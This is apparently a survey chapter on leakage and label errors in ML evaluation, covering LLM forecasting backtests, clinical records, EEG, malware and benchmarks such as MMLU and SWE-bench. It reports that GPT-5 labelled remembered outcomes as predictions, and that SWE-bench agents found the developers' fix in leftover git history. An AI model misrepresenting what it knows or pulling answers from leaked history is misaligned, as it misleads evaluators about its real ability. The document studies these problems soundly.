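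Researchers often try to stop a model from using outcomes it already knows by telling it to answer as if it were an earlier date. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated US facts, including inflation rates and month-end share prices. Each option paired a value with a statement that the model either knew it or was guessing. When the prompt gave a date just before the period in question, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose "I already know the outcome" in 1% of its answers, down from 39% without the date. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% without the date to 75% with it, while chance would give about 27%. When told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 selected Intel's correct closing price for the end of January 2021, $55.51, and marked it as a prediction.

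Qian and colleagues tested the same Llama model and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although it kept choosing the "I know this value" options until early 2023. The recall measure of Gao and colleagues depends on how readily the model answers, so for the last years before the cut-off it may partly reflect unfounded confidence.

### Does recall improve the forecasts?

A model that can recite an outcome doesn't necessarily forecast it better. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared recall and forecasting on the same company results. They first asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month, to find when its accuracy began to fall and when it levelled off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy levelled off in June 2026, four months after OpenAI's stated cut-off date.

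They then asked Sol for the earnings per share of 50 large US companies. Given only the company and the quarter, Sol was close to the right figure (within five cents or 10%, whichever was larger) for 87% of results published before its accuracy began to fall and 31% of those published after its accuracy had reached the lower level. In a separate task, Sol forecast the same figures from financial data and company guidance available the day before the quarter began. Its error roughly doubled between the two periods, but the error of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model used as a control, grew by about as much. Sol's much better recall of the earlier results gave it no detectable advantage in forecasting them, though with 167 company results the test could have missed a small one.

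The same team found signs of an effect when models ranked 30 US shares and funds by expected return. Relative to the older model, the rank correlation between forecast and actual returns fell by an average of 0.33 across four newer models. However, Sol went from 0.13 above the older model to 0.33 below it. Losing access to remembered outcomes could remove a newer model's advantage, but it doesn't explain why that model would do much worse than the older one. The later period covered only three months for three of the four models, so unusual market conditions may explain much of the drop.

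A fall in scores after a model's cut-off is weak evidence that it memorized the earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so none could have memorized them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model's legitimate background knowledge goes out of date after its cut-off, which produces the same pattern as memorized answers. Zhang and Stadie proved that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate the two, however many questions a test contains.

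This objection applies to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026), which had language models trade five large technology shares over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. Between the two periods, the excess return over holding the shares fell by 15 to 22 percentage points for three standard models, and Benhenda attributes the decline to remembered prices. Yet it also fell for two strategies that cannot remember prices, by 10 points for a control that took random positions each day and by 11 for a simple rule that bought recent losers.

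Where recall does influence a forecast, a small amount is enough to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie assume that recall moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which shrinks the squared error to (1 − w)² of what it would be without recall. Suppose a model without recall would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If recall moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

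Measuring the effect requires evidence beyond the scores. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden change in scores exactly at the cut-off, since background knowledge should fade gradually, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. They used the second method on five models that had scored higher before the date under test and found no significant leakage. They found one clear case with the first method, GPT-5.5, whose scores dropped at its December 2025 cut-off by more than those of related models that had made their forecasts in real time.

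Another solution is to train models only on text from before the test period. Brini trained a series of small text encoders, which turn text into numbers for a forecasting model, with yearly cut-offs from 2010 to 2024. Replacing the encoder available at the time with the 2024 one did not improve forecasts of returns, but in two of three families of encoders it did improve searches for the answer to an analyst's question. This supports the view that the damage from later training text depends on the task, at least for small encoders. Researchers have also trained dated series of generative language models, but these are still small. A recent one that Gao and colleagues cite has 4 billion parameters, against 70 billion for the Llama model they tested. The dated models that Qian and colleagues tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters and scored at about chance level even on facts from before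 their cut-offs, so they can't yet substitute for the much larger models that researchers want to evaluate.

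## Records that carry the wrong time in medicine, security and software

Hospital databases record times far more thoroughly than the older earnings-call datasets, down to individual blood tests and drug doses, but researchers who use them still make timing errors. These errors usually happen because a field has no time, or because its time means something other than what the researchers assume.

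### Diagnosis codes that coders add after discharge

After a patient leaves the hospital, trained coders read the notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing. A code can show that the patient had a cardiac arrest, but not on which day. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, therefore describes the codes as generally unsuitable for predicting acute events during a stay.

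Many researchers use the ICD codes from a hospital stay to predict what happens during that stay. Much of the published work relies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two free databases of patient records from a Boston hospital, though the documentation of both warns against this use. To test its effect, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three standard models to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital, using only the ICD codes from the same stay.

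Ramadan and colleagues split 422,534 admissions by date and removed patients from the validation and test sets if they also had admissions in the training set. These precautions could not prevent the leak, because it occurs within a single admission. The three models reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that had also used many other parts of the record.

The most heavily weighted codes explain the scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, enough to raise a patient's risk from the 2% average for all admissions to roughly 80%. Codes for brain death and palliative care also ranked near the top. Deleting the obviously fatal codes would not be enough. One of the models gave considerable weight to a superficial injury of the cornea, probably because clinicians document minor problems when a patient is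 stable.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.97 is leakage. Some codes describe chronic conditions such as diabetes, which doctors usually know about when the patient arrives, so a model could fairly use them. Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on codes from earlier admissions only, which would have separated the leakage from this legitimate information.

They also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC, starting with those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an event in the same stay, 37 (40%) used ICD codes as inputs. The review did not rerun the studies, so it doesn't show how far each score would fall without the codes. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, which appeared in the same month as the review, continues the practice by predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV from each admission's diagnosis and procedure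 codes. It studies how hospital data change over the years, and its model is unlikely to be used at a bedside, but its scores still don't measure how well deaths can be forecast.

Some databases flag conditions that were present on admission. Under US rules, however, coders set this flag after they have assigned the codes, and it becomes available only after the stay ends. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the hospital's system stored each value, and stating in the paper where each type of input came from and when it became available. MIMIC has no storage time for diagnosis codes, so codes from earlier admissions are the safest option.

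Other fields can leak in the same way. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a stay. The team left out diagnosis codes for the reason above. A second audit found that an earlier version of the model had received the total length of the intensive-care stay along with age and sex. Nobody knows that length until the patient leaves, and longer stays were associated with more deaths in this dataset. The team removed the field and replaced all the earlier results.

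Even correctly timed entries leak the outcome if the observation window runs to the end of the stay. Shortly before a death, doctors may order comfort care or stop treatment, and a model that reads those orders has little left to predict. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports results for the first 24 hours, the first 48 hours and the whole stay, and treats the 48-hour result as the main one.

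When a dataset builder uses diagnosis codes as labels, a timing error can produce wrong labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examined a dataset that pairs chest X-rays with hospital records. The code that had merged the two was not public, so the study inferred the label rule by matching the released labels against 75,339 admissions in MIMIC-IV. One rule reproduced every label for 10,477 of 10,479 patients. Under that rule, the builders took the codes from one admission per patient, the last one listed in a file that was not in date order, and copied the resulting labels to all of that patient's X-rays.

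As a result, only 36.0% of the X-rays have labels from their own admission, while 31.9% have labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. A patient whose lungs were clear in 2012 could have a 2012 image marked as showing an infection from 2015. Many patients have the same conditions at every visit, so fewer labels are wrong than these shares suggest. Still, applying the rule to the correct admission changed at least one label for 36.8% of the images. Depending on the condition, between 13% and 56% of the positive labels became negative.

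### When sepsis begins

Some conditions have no definite onset time, even in a perfect medical record. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, develops gradually, and doctors often treat it before they are sure of the diagnosis. Researchers building a dataset therefore need a rule for assigning a starting time from test results and doctors' orders. A prediction model's score depends on that rule and on which predictions count as early enough.

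Epic, a US medical-records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. At the University of Michigan, the model gave each patient a risk score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, collected the scores from 77,582 hospital stays there, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They compared three choices of which scores to count, each time using the patient's highest counted score.

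| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases above the alert threshold | Patients above the threshold who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis) as signs of treatment. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the risk score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them, and the doctor would learn nothing new from an alert at that point.

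The fall in the Epic model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 has another cause, which is that less data is available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Over half of the Epic model's drop therefore probably reflects the difficulty of predicting early, and the rest is consistent with the model relying on doctors' actions.

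Taking the highest score may also have lowered the last figure. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. If patients without sepsis had their scores counted until discharge, they had many more chances to produce a high one, which could explain why the AUC is slightly below 0.5, the value for random guessing. The result still supports the conclusion that the model rarely found sepsis before the doctors did, but it shouldn't be read as a precise measurement.

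Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC before the onset of sepsis was 0.82 to 0.92, and 0.80 to 0.90 when they moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. On the same visits, the old version's AUC before onset was 0.65 to 0.84. The new model therefore seems to depend much less on what doctors have already done. However, the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

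The definition of sepsis matters more than this last cut-off. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one set of predictions from the second version against three common definitions. The predictions, which doctors never saw, covered 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
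|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

The AUC is higher for definitions that place the onset later. Three definitions can't establish a trend, especially since they also select different patients, but the order makes sense because a later onset gives the model more data. The model scored best on SEP-1 even though the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3 labels.

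Dutta and colleagues repeated the test of Kamran and colleagues and found that, for Sepsis-3, discarding all predictions after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUC. This is limited reassurance, because their version of Sepsis-3 sets the onset at the time of a culture or an antibiotic and so already excludes nearly all of those predictions. When they discarded predictions after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues also used Sepsis-3, but they set the onset when a patient first met the full criteria. Two papers can therefore both report an AUC for Sepsis-3 while using different onset times.

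*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the official onset, when the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The survey used only eight cases, and people reading a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. If the figure is even roughly right, though, a model that gives four hours' warning of onset may still alert clinicians later than they would have started treatment.

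Taking each patient's highest score also credits a model for a warning at any time before onset. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 with one highest score per stay and 0.62 when every prediction counted separately. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86 across their sites. The lower, per-prediction figures are more relevant to a hospital deciding whether a particular alert deserves attention.

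### Misstatements that come to light years later

Some labels are correct but arrive late. Companies sometimes publish annual reports that contain errors or fraud and correct them in a restatement, typically two or three years later. Researchers train models to find the reports most likely to be misstated, so that auditors know where to look. A database downloaded today marks a 2001 report as misstated even if nobody discovered the problem until 2005, but a model built in 2003 would have been trained with that report labelled as correct.

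Splitting the reports by date doesn't solve this, because an old report can have a new label. In *Financial misstatement detection*, Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on 32,443 annual reports of US companies from 1998 to 2008. They trained models on three consecutive years and tested them on the next. For a test year with 50 misstated reports, they calculated what share of the 50 reports that the model ranked as most suspicious were misstated.

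Researchers used a commercial database that gives the date of each restatement. Before training, they changed every positive label to negative if the restatement came after the test year. For the test year 2003, the three training years contain 30, 51 and 55 misstated reports. By the end of 2003, companies had restated about 80%, 70% and 50% of these, respectively, so a model built at that time would have had about 88 positive examples instead of 136. Across all the test years, almost 40% of the positive training labels changed.

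With the final labels, a model that read the text of the reports did much better than one that used the financial figures. This advantage disappeared with the labels known at the time, and all the models performed about equally badly. The text had helped because a misstatement usually affects several of a company's annual reports in a row. If a company's 2001 and 2002 reports are already labelled as misstated in the training data, a model only has to recognize the company to guess that the 2003 report is too. Zavitsanos and colleagues confirmed this by training a model only on company names, which did almost as well as the one with the full text. In a real audit in 2003, the earlier misstatements would often still be unknown, so recognizing the company would help little.

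An earlier team had left a two-year gap between the training and test data so that most misstatements had time to surface. When Zavitsanos and colleagues did the same, performance got even worse. The gap removes many mislabeled examples, but it also removes the most recent information about the companies, which matters because business conditions change. Restoring the labels to what people knew at the time keeps the recent reports and at least shows how well a model would have worked.

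Late labels also affect test data, though this was less of a concern for Zavitsanos and colleagues because their reports were more than a decade old. A benchmark that tests on last year's reports will contain too few positives. A model that correctly flags a misstatement nobody has found yet will be marked wrong, and its score will change when someone downloads the labels again a few years later.

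### Brain recordings that reveal when they were made

A model can use time as a clue even when every record in a dataset has the right time. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp through electrodes. The signal drifts slowly, for example because the skin's electrical potential changes, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is doing.

In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues published an EEG dataset in which six people looked at 2,000 photographs from 40 classes. Each person saw all 50 images of a class in a row, half a second each, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The team divided the images at random within each class, 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Their model identified the class of a test image from the EEG signal with 82.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 2.5%. Several later papers used the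 data, including some that tried to reconstruct what a person was seeing.

Every test image came from the same 25-second period as many training images of its class. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that the model had learned to recognize that period rather than the pictures. The released code did better on the released data than the published figure, and Li and colleagues then changed one thing at a time.

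| Test | Accuracy (chance is 2.5%) |
|---|---|
| Original data and split | 93.7% |
| Original data, one millisecond of signal per image | 92.9% |
| Original data without the slow part of the signal (below 14 Hz) | 32.4% |
| Original data, tested on a person who was not in the training data | 2.7% |
| New recording with the images in random order, five classifiers | 0.7–2.7% |
| The same new recording, with the number of the block as the label | Nearly perfect for some classifiers |

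The last two rows are the most informative. In the new recording, each block contained a mixture of classes, and no classifier could identify the pictures. When Li and colleagues gave all the images in a block the same label, regardless of what they showed, accuracy rose to the level of the original study. The millisecond result also suggests that the classifiers relied on a time cue, because a brain's response to a picture unfolds over time and one instant should not be enough to identify it. The test on a new person is weaker evidence, because brain signals differ between people and a model could fail on someone new even if it had not relied on a time cue.

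Members of the original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated the published result and reported accuracy of about 50% on properly filtered data, but disputed that this remaining accuracy also came from timing. They argued that if drift identified the block, it should also identify the blank screens between blocks, which their models classified only slightly better than chance. They also repeated the random-order experiment with block numbers as labels, and accuracy was again only a little above chance. In their view, Li and colleagues had created the problem by recording for over 23 minutes without a break, much longer than the original sessions, leaving the subject inattentive and drift as the main signal.

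In *Confounds in the Data*, a follow-up from the same laboratory as the first critique, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2022) tested the original team's newer model and found the same pattern. Filtering did not always help. When images were shown in random order, one of the classifiers could still identify the block from filtered recordings with 19% to 84% accuracy, depending on the person. Also, when a person sat through the same sequence of classes twice, a model trained on one recording and tested on the other sometimes did far better than chance, with up to 42% accuracy on unfiltered data, apparently because the signal changes in a similar way after the start of each session. With the classes in a different order, accuracy was close to chance.

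These recordings were long, so the objection about breaks still applies. The more recent *NeuroStream* (Abdelmagid, Yusuf and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by using the original data. It reached 71.25% accuracy with the standard split, using only the fast part of the signal, where drift should matter least. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers weakened the link between class and recording session. When they withheld the sessions of the tested classes altogether, the model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

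This supports the critics but can't settle the matter. Each person saw each class only once, so withholding a session also removes that person's examples of the class, which makes the model's task harder even if timing plays no role. No split of this dataset can separate the class from the time of recording, so a new experiment is needed. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) ran a large one in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, with 1,000 images from each of the 40 classes in random order. The data came from a single person and took about as much recording as they considered feasible. Accuracy was only marginally better than chance, though the difference was statistically significant.

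Researchers still group images or tasks by class because this is easier for participants and gives a clearer signal. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024), a benchmark for the same kind of task, shows a run of images from one category and uses the earlier ones for training and the later ones for testing (the first 30 and the last 20 in one version). Accuracy was clearly higher on the first few test images and leveled off by about the fourteenth. A fading time cue would produce this pattern, and *CrossPT-EEG* acknowledges that its precautions reduced the cue without removing it. A similar sign appears in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which uses a dataset where people wrote all the repetitions of one letter in the same part of the session. The model's errors were concentrated between neighbors in the alphabet, such as f and g, which don't look much alike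 on paper. If participants wrote the letters in alphabetical order, the model was partly identifying them by when they were recorded.

### Malware, issue trackers and software repair

Computer security researchers usually want to know whether a detector trained on known malware will recognize next year's, so they have to date each program. An Android app contains a date for its compiled code, but whoever builds the app can set it to anything, and common build tools now overwrite it with a fixed date around 1980. A split based on this date looks chronological but may put new malware in the training set and old malware in the test set. The date on which a scanning service first received the file is harder to fake, but it can be months later than the app's release. Labels can also change over time. Antivirus programs often miss a new malicious file and recognize it a few weeks later, so a label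 taken from today's scan can reflect information that wasn't available when the file appeared.

Issue trackers, where software teams record bugs and requests, have a related problem because reports are edited after they are filed. Suppose a model should predict how long a bug will take to fix, using the report as the user first wrote it. A dataset builder who downloads the report later gets its current version, in which a developer may have raised the priority, assigned the bug to another component and rewritten the title to name the cause. The report's date is correct, but much of its content may be newer. Trackers usually keep a history of changes, which the builder can use to restore each field to its value at the time of the prediction.

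Software repair tests can also contain information from after the date they are meant to represent. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI agent a copy of an open-source project as it stood before developers fixed a particular bug and asks the agent to fix it. In September 2025, a researcher at Meta reported on the benchmark's public issue page that some of these copies still included the project's later version history. Agents had found it with ordinary commands that list or search all recorded changes, and in some cases the history contained the developers' own fix. The project's files had the right date, and the splits and labels were correct. Removing the later history from each copy prevents agents from finding the fix there, but an agent with internet access could still look it up on the project's website.

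## Wrong labels and what they do to a score

A wrong label causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake as the dataset gets credit for it. Wrong labels can therefore lower scores in general and also rank a worse model above a better one.

### How labels go wrong

Some datasets inherit their labels. The tobacco archive behind RVL-CDIP holds about seven million documents, which were categorized after the lawsuits, probably by staff at the library that hosted them. The researchers who built the benchmark in 2015 picked 16 of these categories, partly because each had at least 25,000 documents, and acknowledged that they were "not perfectly distinct". The benchmark came without definitions of the categories, so it was unclear where a scanned bank check belonged. Larson and Leach found checks under both "budget" and "invoice", and press releases under both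 "news article" and "presentation".

Some of the pages have a label but no content. On 494 of them, text-recognition software found the phrase "image not available", which comes from a placeholder for material kept in a depository in Minnesota. The dataset labels 375 of these pages "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with a different label. The benchmark counts their answers on the other 43 as correct.

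Automatic rules label large datasets more cheaply than people do, but less reliably. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They generally found fewer errors in data that people had curated carefully than in data collected largely automatically. The error rate was 0.15% in MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, and about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches from an online game. The game gave players a word to draw and used that word as the label, whatever they drew.

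A correct label can also end up on the wrong example, as when the builders of the chest X-ray dataset copied the diagnoses from one hospital stay to images from another. Datasets often keep examples and labels in separate files and match them by position. Northcutt and colleagues found that three of their ten datasets had no fixed numbering of the examples, so two computers might read them in different orders. If the orders differ, matching by position scores predictions against the labels of other examples. The team published index files to prevent this.

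The label for an exam question is its entry in the answer key, which may be wrong. A programming task has many correct solutions, so a benchmark runs tests on the submitted code, and a test that rejects a working program has the same effect as a wrong key. The grading program can also make errors. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a grader that marks "4.00" wrong because the answer in the key is "4".

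### The arithmetic of a wrong label

Suppose that a share e of the labels in a test set is wrong. A model answers a share a of the rightly labeled items correctly. On the wrongly labeled items, it gives the same wrong answer as the dataset a share q of the time. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + eq

Suppose 6% of a test set's labels are wrong. Model A is right on 95% of the correctly labeled items and gives the wrong label on 10% of the mislabeled ones, so it scores 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 89.9%. Model B is right on 94% of the correctly labeled items but gives the wrong label on 40% of the mislabeled ones, so it scores 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.40 = 90.8%. B ranks first, although A is the better model.

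B scores higher than A whenever e(q_B − q_A) is larger than (1 − e)(a_A − a_B). With 6% wrong labels and a true difference of one point, this happens if B repeats the wrong labels about 16 points more often than A. If B repeats them 30 points more often, as in the example, 3.3% wrong labels are enough to put B ahead.

Wrong labels that follow no pattern rarely have this effect. Suppose a test has 16 categories, and a model that is right 95% of the time spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 15. It will choose any particular wrong category only about 0.3% of the time. For good models q is then close to zero, and every score shrinks by about the same proportion. The danger comes from systematic errors that also occur in the training data, such as memos labeled as letters. A model can learn these errors, and a model that is better at learning from its training data may learn them more thoroughly.

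The formula is exact because it only splits the test set into two parts. But a may not be the model's accuracy on the task as a whole, because people mislabel borderline items more often than easy ones, and models probably find those items harder too.

### A review of 400,000 pages

Larson and Leach had to write the missing definitions of RVL-CDIP's categories before they could judge any label. They drafted criteria after looking at 1,000 training pages from each category, then revised them over about two years while seven student volunteers reviewed every page in the dataset. When a type of document appeared in more than one category, they generally assigned it to the one where it was more common. Checks, for example, went under "budget" because they made up 8.8% of the budget pages the team reviewed and only 3.8% of the invoices. The students marked whether each page fitted its category,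 and the project lead rechecked every page they had rejected or were unsure about.

The review found 10.5% of labels faulty, because 5.2% of all pages fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different category, and 1.5% fit two or more. The share of faulty labels ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. About half of the faulty letters fit no category, and most of the rest are memos.

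The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, from a model called LayoutLLM. A model can score that high only by repeating most of the wrong labels. In the test set, 3,677 of the 40,000 pages fit no category or belong in a different one. A model with 98.8% accuracy makes 480 errors, so even if all of them fell on these pages, it must have given the original label on the other 3,197, or 87% of the 3,677. A classifier that followed the new criteria perfectly would be marked wrong on nearly all of these pages and score about 91%, roughly what researchers reported in 2017 for VGG-16, a much older image network.

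The audit also makes it possible to calculate q for individual models. Larson and Leach scored each model on all the test pages and again on the 35,280 pages whose labels the review had accepted. Putting the two scores into the formula shows how often the model gave the original label on the other 4,700 or so pages, whose labels were faulty or in doubt.

| Model | Score on the original labels | Accuracy on pages with accepted labels (a) | Agreement with the label on the other pages (q) |
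|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3, a neural network that reads text, layout and image | 94.8% | 97.2% | about 77% |
| Linear classifier on text and image features | 93.1% | 96.8% | about 65% |
| Linear classifier on text only | 88.9% | 93.0% | about 58% |
| SigLIP 2, which had no training on RVL-CDIP | 54.0% | 58.8% | about 18% |

On the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scores 1.7 points higher than the simple classifier that uses text and image features. Only about 0.35 points of this lead come from higher accuracy on the accepted pages. The rest, about four fifths, comes from matching faulty or doubtful labels more often. Some of these matches are legitimate, because the original label is one of the valid answers on pages that fit several categories.

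This complication does not affect the 1,166 test pages that received a new category. LayoutLMv3 gave the old, wrong label on 75.8% of them and the corrected one on 15.7%. For the text-only classifier, the figures were 56.8% and 34.6%. Larson and Leach then rescored every model's existing predictions against the corrected labels, leaving out pages with no single agreed category. LayoutLMv3 fell to 94.6%, while the classifier on text and image features rose to 94.8% and took the lead. Rescoring had almost eliminated a difference that looked substantial on the published labels. A lead of 0.2 points means little, though, and LayoutLMv3 regained first place when Larson and Leach retrained both models on corrected labels.

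A model can reproduce a label that the page's content doesn't support if the page contains another clue, as pages in RVL-CDIP often do. About 92% of them have an identification number that the parties to the lawsuits stamped on them, and pages with neighboring numbers tend to have the same category. When Larson and Leach blanked out the numbers, the accuracy of image-only models fell by 12 to 18 points on the pages that the review had questioned but could not relabel, and by only 2 to 4 points on the other pages. The models apparently used the numbers mostly where the content was of little help.

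### Rankings that reverse on mislabeled images

Northcutt and colleagues reported a similar pattern five years earlier. They used a program to pick out suspicious labels, showed each one to five paid online workers, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten test sets were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels.

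The team then compared 34 published models on ImageNet. Correcting or removing the bad labels hardly changed the overall ranking. But on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Thirteen models showed the same tendency on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labelers' systematic mistakes more closely, and that researchers may have chosen recent designs partly because they scored well on the faulty labels.

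The overall ranking held because those mislabeled images made up only 2.9% of the test set, after the team removed images without an agreed label. To simulate a less carefully made dataset, the team removed correctly labeled images at random, which raised the mislabeled share. When that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, though ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones.

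The team's selection of images probably exaggerates the reversal. For ImageNet, the program looked for labels that conflicted with a ResNet-50's predictions, and the set of 1,428 includes only images for which workers preferred the program's suggested label. This favors networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the first two places on the corrected labels. The evidence from RVL-CDIP is stronger because people reviewed every page, regardless of any model's predictions.

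### Exam questions with wrong answer keys

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law and virology, that developers have long used to compare language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of 5,700 of the questions and estimates that 6.49% of the full set contain errors. Virology was the worst subject. About 57% of the virology questions checked had errors, and roughly a third had a wrong answer marked as correct.

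Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to find more wrong labels. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts preferred a different option for the other.

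One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook answer, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

These 61 questions lower every model's score by the same 1.1 percentage points, so they do not change the models' order. Wrong keys on which the models disagree can change it. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that the 2024 check had already corrected, and on 51 of these the models did not all reject the key. Those 51 questions could separate two models by at most 0.9 points, if one always matched the wrong key and the other never did, so they would matter only between models with nearly equal scores. A model that had seen the answer key during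 training would be the most likely to match the wrong keys.

Medical exams show the same pattern. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models on several medical benchmarks. All twelve missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the one in the key. A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, but for only 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing these 125 questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

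A language model is a weaker judge than a panel of doctors, since it may share the mistakes of the models it is checking. In the MMLU study, though, the researchers agreed with the models in 61 of 63 cases. When strong current models all give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key seems more likely to be wrong.

### Tests that reject working programs

The software repair benchmark SWE-bench uses each project's own tests to check whether a fix is correct. Developers usually write these tests together with their own fix, and the tests may check details that the bug report never mentions. For instance, a test may call a new function by the name the developers chose. A fix that solves the problem but gives the function a different name then fails.

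OpenAI had tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench when it created SWE-bench Verified. Progress on the new version had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports OpenAI's audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. A model that solved every fair task and failed every unfair one would therefore score at most about 84%, so unfair tests could account for much of the gap between 80.9% and 100%. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the unaudited tasks, because choosing tasks that models often fail also favors tasks with unfair tests.

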